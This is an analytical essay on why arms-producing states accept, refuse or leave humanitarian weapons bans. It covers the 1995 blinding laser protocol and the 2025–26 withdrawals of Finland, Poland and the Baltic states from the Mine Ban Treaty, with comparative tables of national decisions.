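The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes the beam roughly 100,000 times more intense, and the resulting burn does not heal. Binoculars and gun sights gather more light and make the injury worse.

The American army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a Lockheed Sanders laser that clipped onto an M16 rifle. Officially its target was the enemy's sights and sensors, but the army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that on 31 August 1995 the army ordered 50, plus 25 low-power training versions, for $16.8 million. The army planned to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each. Two other prototypes, the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the hand-held Dazer, went to the Gulf War in 1991, but nobody used them.

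That spring the Chinese company Norinco had shown its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. It weighed 33 kg with its tripod. Norinco claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres and dazzle people at ten. According to the sales leaflet, the weapon's purpose was "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". Less is known about Russian products, but a US intelligence report of July 1996 ranked Russia first in the world in developing blinding lasers, according to Human Rights Watch (1998).

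### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings, and in 1994 it published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

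By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Army lawyers had concluded the year before that permanently blinding soldiers was lawful.

In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and Red Cross lobbying with prompting a high-level Pentagon study. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. Perry found little enthusiasm for the weapon among his senior officers. Arkin quotes a Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, as saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

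The Pentagon also had to consider the danger to its own troops. The Marine Corps warned that marines would "risk permanent blindness" if they used binoculars when facing an enemy with lasers, and China's Norinco was now advertising a laser weapon. The Red Cross expected mass-produced lasers to cost about as much as ordinary rifles. An army that relied heavily on optical sights therefore had good reason to want nobody to have them.

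On 1 September, the day after the LCMS order, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations. Human Rights Watch suspected he had chosen the words to protect the LCMS. But in October the Pentagon cancelled the weapon, after spending $23 million on it. A spokesman said it had little real value and its backpack kept a soldier from carrying anything else, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

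### The wording and what it leaves legal

The Red Cross had proposed the rule "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered deliberate blinding with any device. Britain and the United States objected to a general rule against blinding people with lasers because soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that the conference should worry about potential victims rather than potential war criminals.

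Negotiators based Article 1 on Perry's policy. The article bans laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or as one of several, "to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The Red Cross secured the wording that covers weapons with several functions. The French delegation had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use.

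The other articles loosen the rule further. Article 2 tells governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use. Article 4 sets the threshold for blindness at visual acuity below 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person at that level sees at 20 feet what people with normal sight see at 200. A soldier who lost sight in only one eye would not count as blinded. An eye specialist told delegates in Vienna that the scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina.

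| Laser | What it does | Why it stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Range-finder | Measures the distance to a target | Its purpose is not to blind |
| Target designator | Marks a target for another weapon | Its purpose is not to blind |
| Dazzler | Overwhelms sight for a time | The blindness is meant to be temporary |
| Anti-sensor laser | Jams or damages cameras and night sights | Its target is equipment |
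| Laser aimed at binoculars or gun sights | Passes through the lenses into the user's eye | The vision is "enhanced", though lawyers dispute this reading |

Binoculars are the hardest case, because a laser blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Arkin reads the protocol's text as protecting only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is not a side effect, since the attacker causes it directly and on purpose. Her reading fits the protocol's aim better, but the United States had asked for the words "unenhanced vision" to keep weapons against optical systems outside the ban.

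A laser that dazzles from far away can blind from close up. Human Rights Watch reported that by 1998 American developers appeared to be adapting some of the earlier blinding weapons for use as dazzlers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* notes that the American systems that survived the protocol are now defined strictly as electronic countermeasures. Range-finders and blinding weapons can use similar wavelengths and power, so the negotiators could hardly have distinguished them by technical specifications. They defined the banned weapons by purpose instead, but that definition relies heavily on what the maker says a weapon is for.

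### Why the owners gave it up

The best-supported explanation for the ban's acceptance is the weapon's low military worth. A soldier firing a laser could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, and in a large battle guided missiles and accurate guns already did the job better. Human Rights Watch made this assessment while campaigning for the ban, but Lodal and Perry's senior officers had expressed similar doubts before the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS. The Marine Corps did rank a laser countermeasure system fourteenth among 29 items it needed for close combat, but the weapon's supporters never established a need that other weapons could not meet.

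The same conference deadlocked over landmines, which armies already used and held in large numbers. The governments and the voting rule were the same, so the weapons themselves probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

It is harder to argue that governments had spent little money, since by some estimates the United States had put more than $400 million into research and testing without fully fielding a system. But the ban was easy to accept in other ways, because there were no large stocks to destroy and no army had built its plans around the weapon. Lockheed Sanders lost future orders under a programme that Human Rights Watch valued at $275 million, more than Instalaza later claimed from Spain. Neither Doswald-Beck nor Arkin mentions any resistance from the company.

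The definition made the protocol acceptable to Washington. The American delegation told the conference that it would agree only if the United States could keep lasers for "targeting, range-finding or countering optical or electro-optical devices". Japan and the European Union also wanted to protect other military lasers. Doswald-Beck says most states would have accepted a ban on blinding as a method of warfare, but the conference required consensus. Low military worth better explains why the Pentagon dropped the LCMS, since Perry's wording would arguably have allowed it.

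Much less is known about why China and Russia accepted the ban. Russia had spoken in favour of one in 1994. Before the conference, China took no position beyond asking it to concentrate on landmines, but it then negotiated constructively. It objected that a German draft was too weak because the draft would not have covered a soldier who blinded people without orders. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market afterwards.

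### Whether it helps to act early

Governments rarely regulate a weapon before armies use it widely. A 2025 article in *International Affairs* examines three attempts to do so: the 1868 declaration against explosive bullets, the rules on aerial bombing that began in 1899, and the laser protocol.

Regulating a weapon early is difficult because it has few or no victims, so campaigners cannot appeal to public shock and governments can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Nobody knows how the technology will develop, so a rule may cover too much or too little. Enthusiasts also tend to exaggerate what a new weapon will do, and governments are reluctant to give up something that might win wars. The laser campaigners compensated for the lack of victims by comparing lasers with poison gas. The arms fair in the Philippines then helped show that the weapon was real.

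But uncertainty about a weapon's value can also help a ban win support. Britain refused to ratify a five-year ban from 1899 on dropping explosives from balloons, then supported extending it in 1907 because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. A government may back a ban on a promising weapon if it expects its rivals to gain more from it. Later negotiators can also build on an early rule. The ban on explosive bullets helped other governments argue in 1899 against Britain's expanding "dum-dum" bullets, and Britain gave way by 1907.

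The article's broader claim is that early rules are usually worth having even when they fail. This is hard to test because any later agreement can be counted as a delayed success. The rules on bombing did little to protect cities in two world wars, and governments did not agree a formal set of rules on air attacks against targets on land until 1977. Early rules can also become outdated. A Just Security article criticises the laser ban for assuming that blindness is incurable, even though medicine is making progress in treating it.

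The laser case suggests that a ban has a better chance during a fairly short period in a weapon's development. The proposal failed in 1986 because few governments believed the weapon was a real prospect. By 1995 they could see it for sale, but no army yet depended on it. American military intelligence thought that lasers had probably already injured soldiers' eyes in the war between Iran and Iraq, possibly because troops had deliberately aimed range-finders at people.

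### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic proposed the protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their paper, *Precedent for Preemption*, argues that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons both offend public conscience, threaten civilians and could spread easily to armed groups and repressive governments, and that a specific treaty would settle doubts about existing law in both cases. It also notes that the protocol did not hinder other uses of lasers, which still guide weapons and now correct eyesight.

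Crootof (2015), an American law professor, replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own history of weapons bans with a similar study by Sean Watts to produce twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include an ineffective weapon, alternatives that do the same job, a clear and narrow scope, and detectable violations. She found that only one, campaigning by civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already used such weapons, which can react faster than people and operate where people would not survive. Governments had not agreed which systems a ban would cover, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a weapon had acted on its own.

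Blinding lasers fit her list much better, though not perfectly. They lack indiscriminate effects, for example, another of her twelve factors, and their novelty at first counted against the campaign. The gap is still wide on the factors that mattered most in Vienna, which were military value and a definition that excluded useful weapons. *Precedent for Preemption* concedes that autonomous weapons are a much broader class and could transform warfare, but treats this as a reason to ban them sooner. That reason does not make the governments developing the weapons more likely to accept a ban.

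The distinction between blinding lasers and other lasers is also a weaker guide to autonomous weapons than it looks. Negotiators could separate lasers by purpose, because measuring a distance is different from blinding a soldier. An autonomous weapon can have the same purpose as one that a person controls, and the difference is whether a person or the weapon chooses the target.

Crootof thought governments might still regulate autonomous weapons if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons. She preferred a new framework treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, she backed Human Rights Watch's proposal for a formal expert group in the CCW. The CCW's members agreed to set up that group in December 2016.

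## Finland, Poland and the Baltic states leave the treaties

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions before March 2025. Within a year, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all NATO members that border Russia, had left the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

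### Six exits in under a year

Lithuania was the only one of the five states that had joined the cluster munition treaty, and it left that treaty first. Its government argued that Russia was using the weapon in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule it out. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, so leaving gave its army the option to use them but no new weapons.

In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown sharply and that their armies needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced in April that Finland also intended to leave. All five states gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). A state's exit takes effect six months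 after its notice.

| State | Treaty | Vote in parliament (for–against) | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 103–1, July 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Latvia | Mine Ban Treaty | 66–14, April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 107–0, May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | Mine Ban Treaty | 81–1, June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 157–18, June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
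| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 413–15 (lower house), June 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No other state has followed the five out of the mine treaty. The five differed in how much they wanted mines. Poland wants them for the East Shield, the fortifications it is building along its eastern border, and its deputy defence minister repeated on the day of the exit that mines were a defence against Russia, as Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) reports. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to make, store or use them. Estonia seems to have left mainly to stay in step with its neighbours. A Polish Press Agency text on upmp.news describes the exits by Finland and the Baltic states as "regional solidarity".

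### What Finland had given up

Finland's government studied the military disadvantages of the mine ban before joining, and it published its reasoning again when it left. Both accounts are in *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen om uppsägning av konventionen* (2025), its bill asking parliament to approve the exit.

In 2003 and 2004 a working group from the defence and foreign ministries and the armed forces studied the military role of anti-personnel mines in Finland. It found that the mines suited the terrain and that a large conscript army could learn to use them quickly. They stopped enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines, slowed an advance and made attackers afraid of mined ground, without anyone having to fire them. In its interim report, the group added that mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale attack. The two ministries failed to agree on recommendations,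 and the final report set out their separate positions on when Finland should join the mine ban treaty and how to replace the mines.

The government decided in 2004 to join in 2012 anyway, because it wanted Finland to support arms control and humanitarian law. Between 2012 and 2015 Finland destroyed its stock of 1,029,763 banned mines, except for some it kept for training. It also spent about €200 million on replacements, including modern anti-tank mines, directional charges, night-vision equipment and drones. The purchases went to plan, but the government says they could never fully replace a weapon that closes off ground for a long time without anyone attending to it. The million new mines that Finland now wants should cost about €100 million, half of what it spent on the replacements.

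Finland's view of the threat had changed in the meantime. In 2012 the government called the danger of a large-scale attack small, though it did not rule one out. By 2024 it was telling parliament that Finland must be ready for extensive warfare lasting several years. The working group had said more than twenty years earlier, when Finland was preparing to join the treaty, that the value of mines would depend on this threat. That reasoning predates the request to leave, although a government making such a request will naturally describe the danger as grave.

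### Whether an ally's protection kept members in

Finland joined the mine ban treaty eleven years before it entered NATO in April 2023, and left the treaty two years after. This is the opposite of what one would expect if an ally's protection made it easier to give up a weapon.

In June 2022, less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Finnish Defence Forces' *Jalkaväkimiinakiellosta irtautuminen ja jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron salliminen* (2022) gave parliament the military's opinion on an earlier proposal to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland had no ally bound to defend it at that point, but it stayed in the treaty for another three years.

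Defenders of the alliance explanation could argue that it depends on how far a government trusts its ally. New European doubts about American help may have contributed to the withdrawals, since the five states gave notice in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. But those doubts cannot explain Lithuania's vote on cluster munitions, which came in July 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. In its bill, the Finnish government also presented mines as part of what Finland must be able to do both with its own resources and as part of NATO, not as a substitute for allied help.

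NATO membership may have made leaving easier. The five countries would defend neighbouring territory together, so each exit strengthened the case for the next, and their most powerful ally, the United States, had never accepted the ban.

### The mines and the firms

The arms industry did not obviously drive the withdrawals. Of the four main purchasing plans, the two for the banned weapon are the furthest from a contract.

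| State | Type of mine | Size of the plan | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Anti-personnel | More than ten million mines | Consulting manufacturers, July 2026 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel | One million mines, about €100 million | Canvassing manufacturers, October 2026 |
| Lithuania | Anti-tank | €500 million over ten years | €22.8 million contract signed with a local firm |
| Latvia | Anti-tank | Not announced | Memorandum signed for a factory, to open in 2028 |

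The Mine Ban Treaty never covered anti-tank mines, so Lithuania and Latvia could have ordered them without leaving. *After leaving Ottawa Convention, Lithuania eyes domestic landmine production* (2025), a report by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT, describes five Lithuanian firms that were considering bidding but feared that the specifications favoured Polish mines. One of the businessmen said Lithuania had never produced a weapon of that legal category. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence later signed its contract with Eksplosita. Latvia's partner is the German arms maker Dynamit Nobel Defence, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding signed for the establishment of an anti-tank mine production* (2026).

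Finland had no private mine makers waiting for the ban to end. The Defence Forces had made most of the old mines themselves, to a 1960s design. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish news agency report, quotes Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, as saying that about half a dozen firms could make mines. Some already make explosive charges and grenades, and others are machine shops. The government plans no subsidy to get them started.

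Finland's timetable for producing mines has also slipped twice. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Finland and Lithuania would begin production in 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *Lithuania, Finland pivot to landmine production, potentially supplying to Ukraine, Reuters reports*, 2025). When Finland's exit took effect in January 2026, officials expected the first models in 2027 (Euromaidan Press, *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*, 2026). By October 2026 the army hoped to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028 (Dominican Republic Post, *Finland seeking one million land mines as it eyes Russian threat*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Companies that had lobbied for the exit would probably have been better prepared to start production.

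Poland is the harder case. Its most likely supplier is Belma, a Bydgoszcz company that has worked on mines, fuzes and explosive charges for the Polish army for 75 years. Its head, Jarosław Zakrzewski, interviewed in Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony*, welcomed the exit and said Belma had been preparing for larger orders for years and had raised its capacity for anti-tank weapons 35-fold. He was competing with several other firms for the contract and had reason to sound prepared, so the interview is poor evidence that Belma pushed the government to leave.

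Because the treaty allowed anti-tank mines, Poland kept a working mine manufacturer, Belma, throughout its membership. Belma's factory, suppliers and skilled workers were still there when the government wanted anti-personnel mines again. In Italy, Valsella had too few buyers for its anti-tank mines and did not survive as a mine maker.

Estonia is a smaller example of the army acting first. A board member of the Estonian firm Terramil said that it had developed its M-13 anti-personnel mine because the military asked for one (Williams, 2022, *Eurosatory 2022*). Work had begun about a year earlier, before Russia's full-scale invasion, while Estonia was still in the treaty. The M-13 holds 12 kilograms of explosive and 1,200 steel pellets, which makes it more like a very large Claymore than a mine that people step on. The treaty would have allowed Estonia to have it if a soldier had to fire it.

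The treaty pushes a state that leaves towards making its own mines, because the remaining members cannot legally sell it any. Most of Finland's usual suppliers are still members. Mikkonen's interviewer could name the United States, South Korea and Israel as countries that trade arms with Finland and have long been outside the treaty. Finland therefore partly needs to make its own mines, though its army has not ruled out buying abroad.

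Once the factories exist, they will need customers. Mikkonen thought that Poland and the Baltic states might be interested in Finnish mines, and Zakrzewski named the Baltic states as a market for Belma. *MSPO 2026* (Muczyński 2026) reports that Belma and the Finnish company Patria agreed at an arms fair in September 2026 to fit Belma's mine-scattering system to a Patria vehicle. Common Dreams reported that Polish plans in late 2025 included possible exports of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The threat came before this industry, but in a few years the industry may give governments a new reason to stay out, much as rocket exports probably did in Brazil.

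### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. A state may give notice at any time, but if it is taking part in an armed conflict when the six months' notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. In July his government told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead.

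The Ukrainian foreign ministry says that Russia, which never joined the mine ban treaty, has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", Global Rift reports. Ukraine claims that it may therefore set aside certain treaty obligations while it is fighting an international armed conflict.

The legal objection to suspending the treaty is strong. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Its negotiators also considered members at war and chose to keep them in. If members could suspend their duties when fighting began, the ban would bind them mainly when they had no use for mines. Switzerland's government decided in October 2025 to object to Ukraine's suspension on these grounds, according to a notice on the Counter-IED Report website,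 and Canada rejects the suspension too. That December the members, meeting in Geneva without Ukraine, declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

The treaty's member states could do little more than state their position. Their report called on Ukraine to "further engage" with the treaty but set no penalty. UN News reported campaigners' evidence of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appeared to have dropped, though the extent of that use was unclear.

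### The case for staying

At the same meeting the members expressed "regret" over the five departures. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Prince Mired of Jordan, the treaty's special envoy, warned that the treaty risked losing its "teeth". Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security fears, while others said no military value could outweigh the harm mines cause.

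Denying that mines have military value is the less convincing reply. Mikkonen said Finnish officers had discussed types of mine and their effects with Ukrainians, and that what they learned was one reason for leaving the treaty. Antti Häkkänen, Finland's defence minister, argued that the war in Ukraine had shown drones had not replaced traditional weapons, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*.

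Defenders of the ban have a stronger argument when they point to the long-term effects of mines. Mark Hiznay of the Landmine Monitor said that clearing land and helping victims can take decades and enormous resources (Common Dreams, 2025). In Ukraine, about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, may contain mines or other unexploded ordnance.

Finland's army says it will lay no live mines in peacetime, train with harmless copies, and know where its mines are after a war and be able to clear them. Most Finnish mine accidents happened after the Second World War in Lapland, where retreating German troops had laid mines. Those accidents are a warning, but they are better evidence of the danger of an enemy's minefields than of how well Finland would keep its own records.

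Some members exposed to Russia have stayed, including Norway, which borders Russia and belongs to NATO. In April 2025 its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that he regretted Finland's decision, and that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines. Norway is less exposed than Finland, because its Russian border is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, whereas Finland's is 1,340 kilometres long. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty. Moldova remains a member even though it has Russian troops on its territory and no ally obliged to defend it. A nearby threat evidently makes leaving more likely but not inevitable.

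### How firmly a producer is bound

A member of the mine treaty that is at peace can leave six months after giving notice. The five states also needed parliamentary approval, unlike American presidents when they reversed US mine policy. This was a weak obstacle because hardly any legislators voted against leaving. Latvia was the only one of the five where opponents cast at least a sixth of the votes.

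Italy, Britain, France, Germany and Spain gave up larger arms businesses than the departing states did, but so far they remain in both treaties. The Spanish firm Instalaza, for example, lost far more from the cluster munition ban than any Finnish firm lost from the mine ban. None of these five countries has a land border with Russia. Their record shows that a producer can keep such a promise for many years, but it is little evidence of what a producer would do if it began to expect an invasion.

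The treaty's requirement to destroy stockpiles still affects Finland, although the treaty no longer binds it. Finland gave notice in July 2025 and was free of its obligations by January 2026, but it does not expect to begin making new mines until 2028. Mikkonen says that mines keep for more than 50 years in storage. If Finland had stopped production but kept its million mines, its army could have used them again from the day the exit took effect.

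## When producers accept a ban: the cases compared

Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty when its government thought an invasion unlikely, and left after deciding it had to prepare for one. The table compares that exit with 13 other decisions by arms-producing states and shows whether each of the six conditions held when the government decided. "Partly" means a condition held with a serious qualification, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge.

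| Case | Low military worth | Small industrial cost | Legal substitute | Protection by an ally | Forum without a veto | Pressure at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, mines: accepted | Present: invasion threat gone | Present: trade had collapsed | Partly: anti-tank mines | Present: NATO | Partly: most steps came earlier | Present: bills, protests |
| South Africa, mines: accepted | Present: border wars over | Partly: state-owned firms, cost unclear | Partly: anti-vehicle mines | Absent: no defence pact | Partly: own ban came first | Unclear |
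| Britain, cluster munitions: accepted | Partly: ministry wanted the M85, retired generals did not | Present: made under licence | Partly: sensor-fuzed shells, made abroad | Present: NATO | Present: Dublin | Present: press, campaigners |
| France, cluster munitions: accepted | Present: most stocks of limited use | Partly: lost the Ogre, kept BONUS | Present: BONUS, APACHE | Present: NATO | Present: Dublin | Unclear |
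| Germany, cluster munitions: accepted | Partly: replacement already planned | Present: firms made the replacement | Present: SMArt 155 | Present: NATO | Present: Dublin | Unclear |
| Sweden, cluster munitions: accepted | Absent: wanted to keep its weapons | Partly: lost the BK-90, kept BONUS | Present: BONUS | Absent: outside NATO then | Present: Dublin | Unclear |
| Spain, cluster munitions: accepted | Unclear | Absent: Instalaza lost its orders | Partly: sensor-fuzed shells, made abroad | Present: NATO | Present: Dublin | Unclear |
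| United States, blinding lasers: accepted | Present: no requirement found | Partly: one programme cancelled | Present: dazzlers, guided missiles | Absent: it protects others | Absent: CCW | Present: Congress, campaigners |
| United States, mines: refused | Absent: Korea, mixed systems | Present: production had ended | Absent: still looking for one | Absent: it protects others | Present: Oslo | Present: campaigners, politicians |
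| United States, cluster munitions: refused | Absent: plans for large wars | Partly: Textron's bomb | Absent: single-warhead shells rated worse | Absent: it protects others | Present: stayed away | Partly: Congress curbed exports |
| South Korea, cluster munitions: refused | Absent: northern border | Partly: exports of unknown size | Absent: none for 20 years | Present: United States | Present: stayed away | Unclear |
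| Brazil, cluster munitions: refused | Present: never fired one | Absent: Avibras's rocket trade | Partly: single-warhead rockets | Unclear: no hostile neighbour | Present: stayed away | Partly: bills failed |
| Finland, mines: left | Absent: preparing for invasion | Present: no private makers | Partly: replacements fell short | Present: NATO | Present: treaty in force | Absent: 157–18 to leave |
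| Poland, mines: left | Absent: border defences | Partly: Belma had other work | Partly: anti-tank mines | Present: NATO | Present: treaty in force | Absent: 413–15 to leave |

Low military worth and the availability of a legal substitute best distinguish the acceptances from the refusals and exits. At least one of these factors was clearly present in six of the eight acceptances, but in only one of the six refusals and exits. They therefore classify 11 of the 14 decisions correctly, and the exceptions are Britain, Spain and Brazil. That score makes the pattern look more reliable than it is, because the pattern was drawn from these same cases.

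The other conditions explain less of the outcomes. South Africa and Sweden accepted bans without an ally's protection, while South Korea refused and Finland and Poland withdrew despite having it. Industrial cost was small for Italy, which accepted, but also for the United States, which refused the mine ban. Pressure at home clearly affected the timing in Britain, but its overall role is hard to assess because the evidence is thin for five of the eight acceptances.

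Every refusing state could have joined a treaty negotiated in a forum without a veto, so the forum cannot explain which states accept a ban, though it helps explain how strict the text is. *'Rhetorical Entrapment', Arguing, and Bargaining in International Negotiations for Weapons Prohibitions* (2010), a seminar abstract from IBEI, a Barcelona research institute, argues that only states committed to the humanitarian aim could take part in the stand-alone talks. A government that joined the talks for other reasons then had to argue in humanitarian terms. This happened to Britain, while South Korea and Brazil avoided it by not attending.

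### A rule that can fail

A producer accepts a humanitarian ban when its armed forces can do without the weapon, either because they no longer expect the war they kept it for or because a weapon that remains legal can replace it. It refuses the ban, or later withdraws, when it expects a war in which no legal weapon could replace the banned one.

The evidence that a weapon is irreplaceable has to predate the state's decision, because calling a weapon irreplaceable whenever a state keeps it would make this rule true by definition. Such early evidence exists for some cases. In 2007, the year before the treaty, a South Korean official told the Americans that upgrading the country's stocks would cost too much, and the French ministry reviewed its own stocks. Finland's working group tied the value of mines to the threat of a large attack two decades before the government changed its view of that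 threat. The rule would be in doubt if a producer joined a ban soon after its defence ministry had concluded that it could not replace the weapon, or if a producer refused to give up a weapon that its army did not want and its firms could not sell.

The rule concerns what governments believe, which may be mistaken. *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the usual justifications for mines are "divorced from battlefield realities". The Lieber Institute's *The Disarmament Treaties Prohibiting Anti-Personnel Mines and Cluster Munitions* (2025) describes the case of critics who call some of the prohibitions unrealistic for states that border Russia. If the Red Cross post is right, Finland left for a bad reason, but its departure still fits the rule.

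The timing of the treaties also suggests that states accept bans more readily when they need the weapons less. Erickson's *Changing History* recounts how some people recognised the human cost of mines and cluster munitions in the 1970s, but opposition within and between states defeated attempts to control them. The treaties came after the Cold War, when European armies no longer faced the main war they had kept these weapons for. Campaigners were also much better organised by then, so the reduced threat does not fully explain the treaties.

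### What producers ask for in return

Producers that accepted a ban usually asked for concessions, and the important ones concerned other weapons and allies. France kept BONUS and APACHE, Germany kept SMArt 155, and the United States kept its range-finders and anti-sensor lasers. Britain and other NATO members got a clause allowing them to fight beside allies that still used cluster munitions. Producers rarely asked for money. Italy's parliament dropped its plans to help the mine firms, and Spain's courts rejected Instalaza's claim for compensation.

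Requests to keep the banned weapon itself were much less successful. Other delegations rejected an American exception for mines in Korea, a British exemption for the M85 and a British transition period. The final cluster munition treaty also banned Spain's mortar bomb and Sweden's BK-90. The distinction between a different weapon and an exempted one depended partly on bargaining, since a SMArt shell also releases submunitions. But a producer had a far better chance of keeping its weapon if it could persuade other governments that the weapon did not cause the harm they wanted to stop.

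### The cases that strain the rule

Britain's defence secretary still wanted the M85 in January 2008, but Britain gave it up in May. Under the rule, Britain should have refused, or at least resisted for longer. Retired generals thought the army could manage without the weapon, so the case only partly contradicts the rule. But it suggests that a prime minister who wants a treaty can overrule a defence ministry that wants a weapon but does not desperately need it.

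Brazil breaks the rule in the opposite direction, because its forces hardly needed cluster munitions and it still refused the ban, probably to protect a company's exports. The rule therefore needs a second clause, that a government may also refuse a ban to protect a valuable trade. That makes Spain harder to explain, because it accepted the ban and let Instalaza bear the loss. The sums may explain part of the difference. An Avibras director put the company's cluster munition income at $60–70 million a year, whereas Instalaza's claims for all its lost business came to €40–60 million. Spain also belonged to the European Union, where most governments were joining the ban.

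Belgium's ban on cluster munitions is harder to explain by the size of the trade. Belgium adopted it at the urging of campaigners, especially Handicap International, and "despite strong resistance from arms manufacturers", according to Garcia (2012) in *Banning Evil*. She attributes the ban to moral reasons and to Belgium's earlier law against mines, and says that NATO allies resented it. Belgium may have had little military need for the weapon, which would fit the rule, but the industry's objections did not prevent the ban.

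Estonia left the mine ban treaty with no plans to make, store or use mines, and Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty without owning any cluster munitions. Neither exit filled a gap in the army's arsenal. Solidarity with neighbours and a wish to keep options open seem to have been enough reason to leave once the threat had grown. Finland stayed in the mine ban treaty for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so while the rule may predict the direction of a government's move, it is a poor guide to the timing.

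### Evidence from larger numbers of states

Simple counts suggest that making a weapon is a smaller obstacle to supporting a ban than one might expect. The 107 states that adopted the cluster munition treaty in Dublin included 17 of the 34 that had produced the weapon and 7 of the 14 that had used it, according to Fandom's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a wiki article. Half of the producers backed the text, compared with a little under 60% of all other states.

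Owning the weapon seems to matter more. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Assessing the likelihood of the 77 non-signatories joining the CCM* found that 61 of the 77 had never produced cluster munitions, but 43 had stocks or probably did, and 28 had none. Since 42 states have destroyed stocks under the treaty, states with stocks split about evenly between joining and staying out. Roughly three in four states without stocks signed. These figures are approximate and come from different years. The coalition also found that 45 of the 77 belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty. Many governments, like Brazil's, therefore decided on each weapon separately.

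Regional differences in Mine Ban Treaty membership fit the idea that threats matter, though regions differ in many other ways. Members come overwhelmingly from Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*. Only about half of the countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and in the Asia-Pacific, have signed.

Statistical studies can account for several such differences at once. Brender's *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* (2018) used data on 186 countries from 1975 to 2010 to estimate both how many arms control treaties a country ratified and whether it ratified a particular one. The results support the idea that democracies and fast-growing countries ratify more. The study also found that states more often ratify treaties that are easy to comply with. The rule would predict this, but most of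 the countries in such a sample never made the weapons in question, so the finding is weak evidence about producers.

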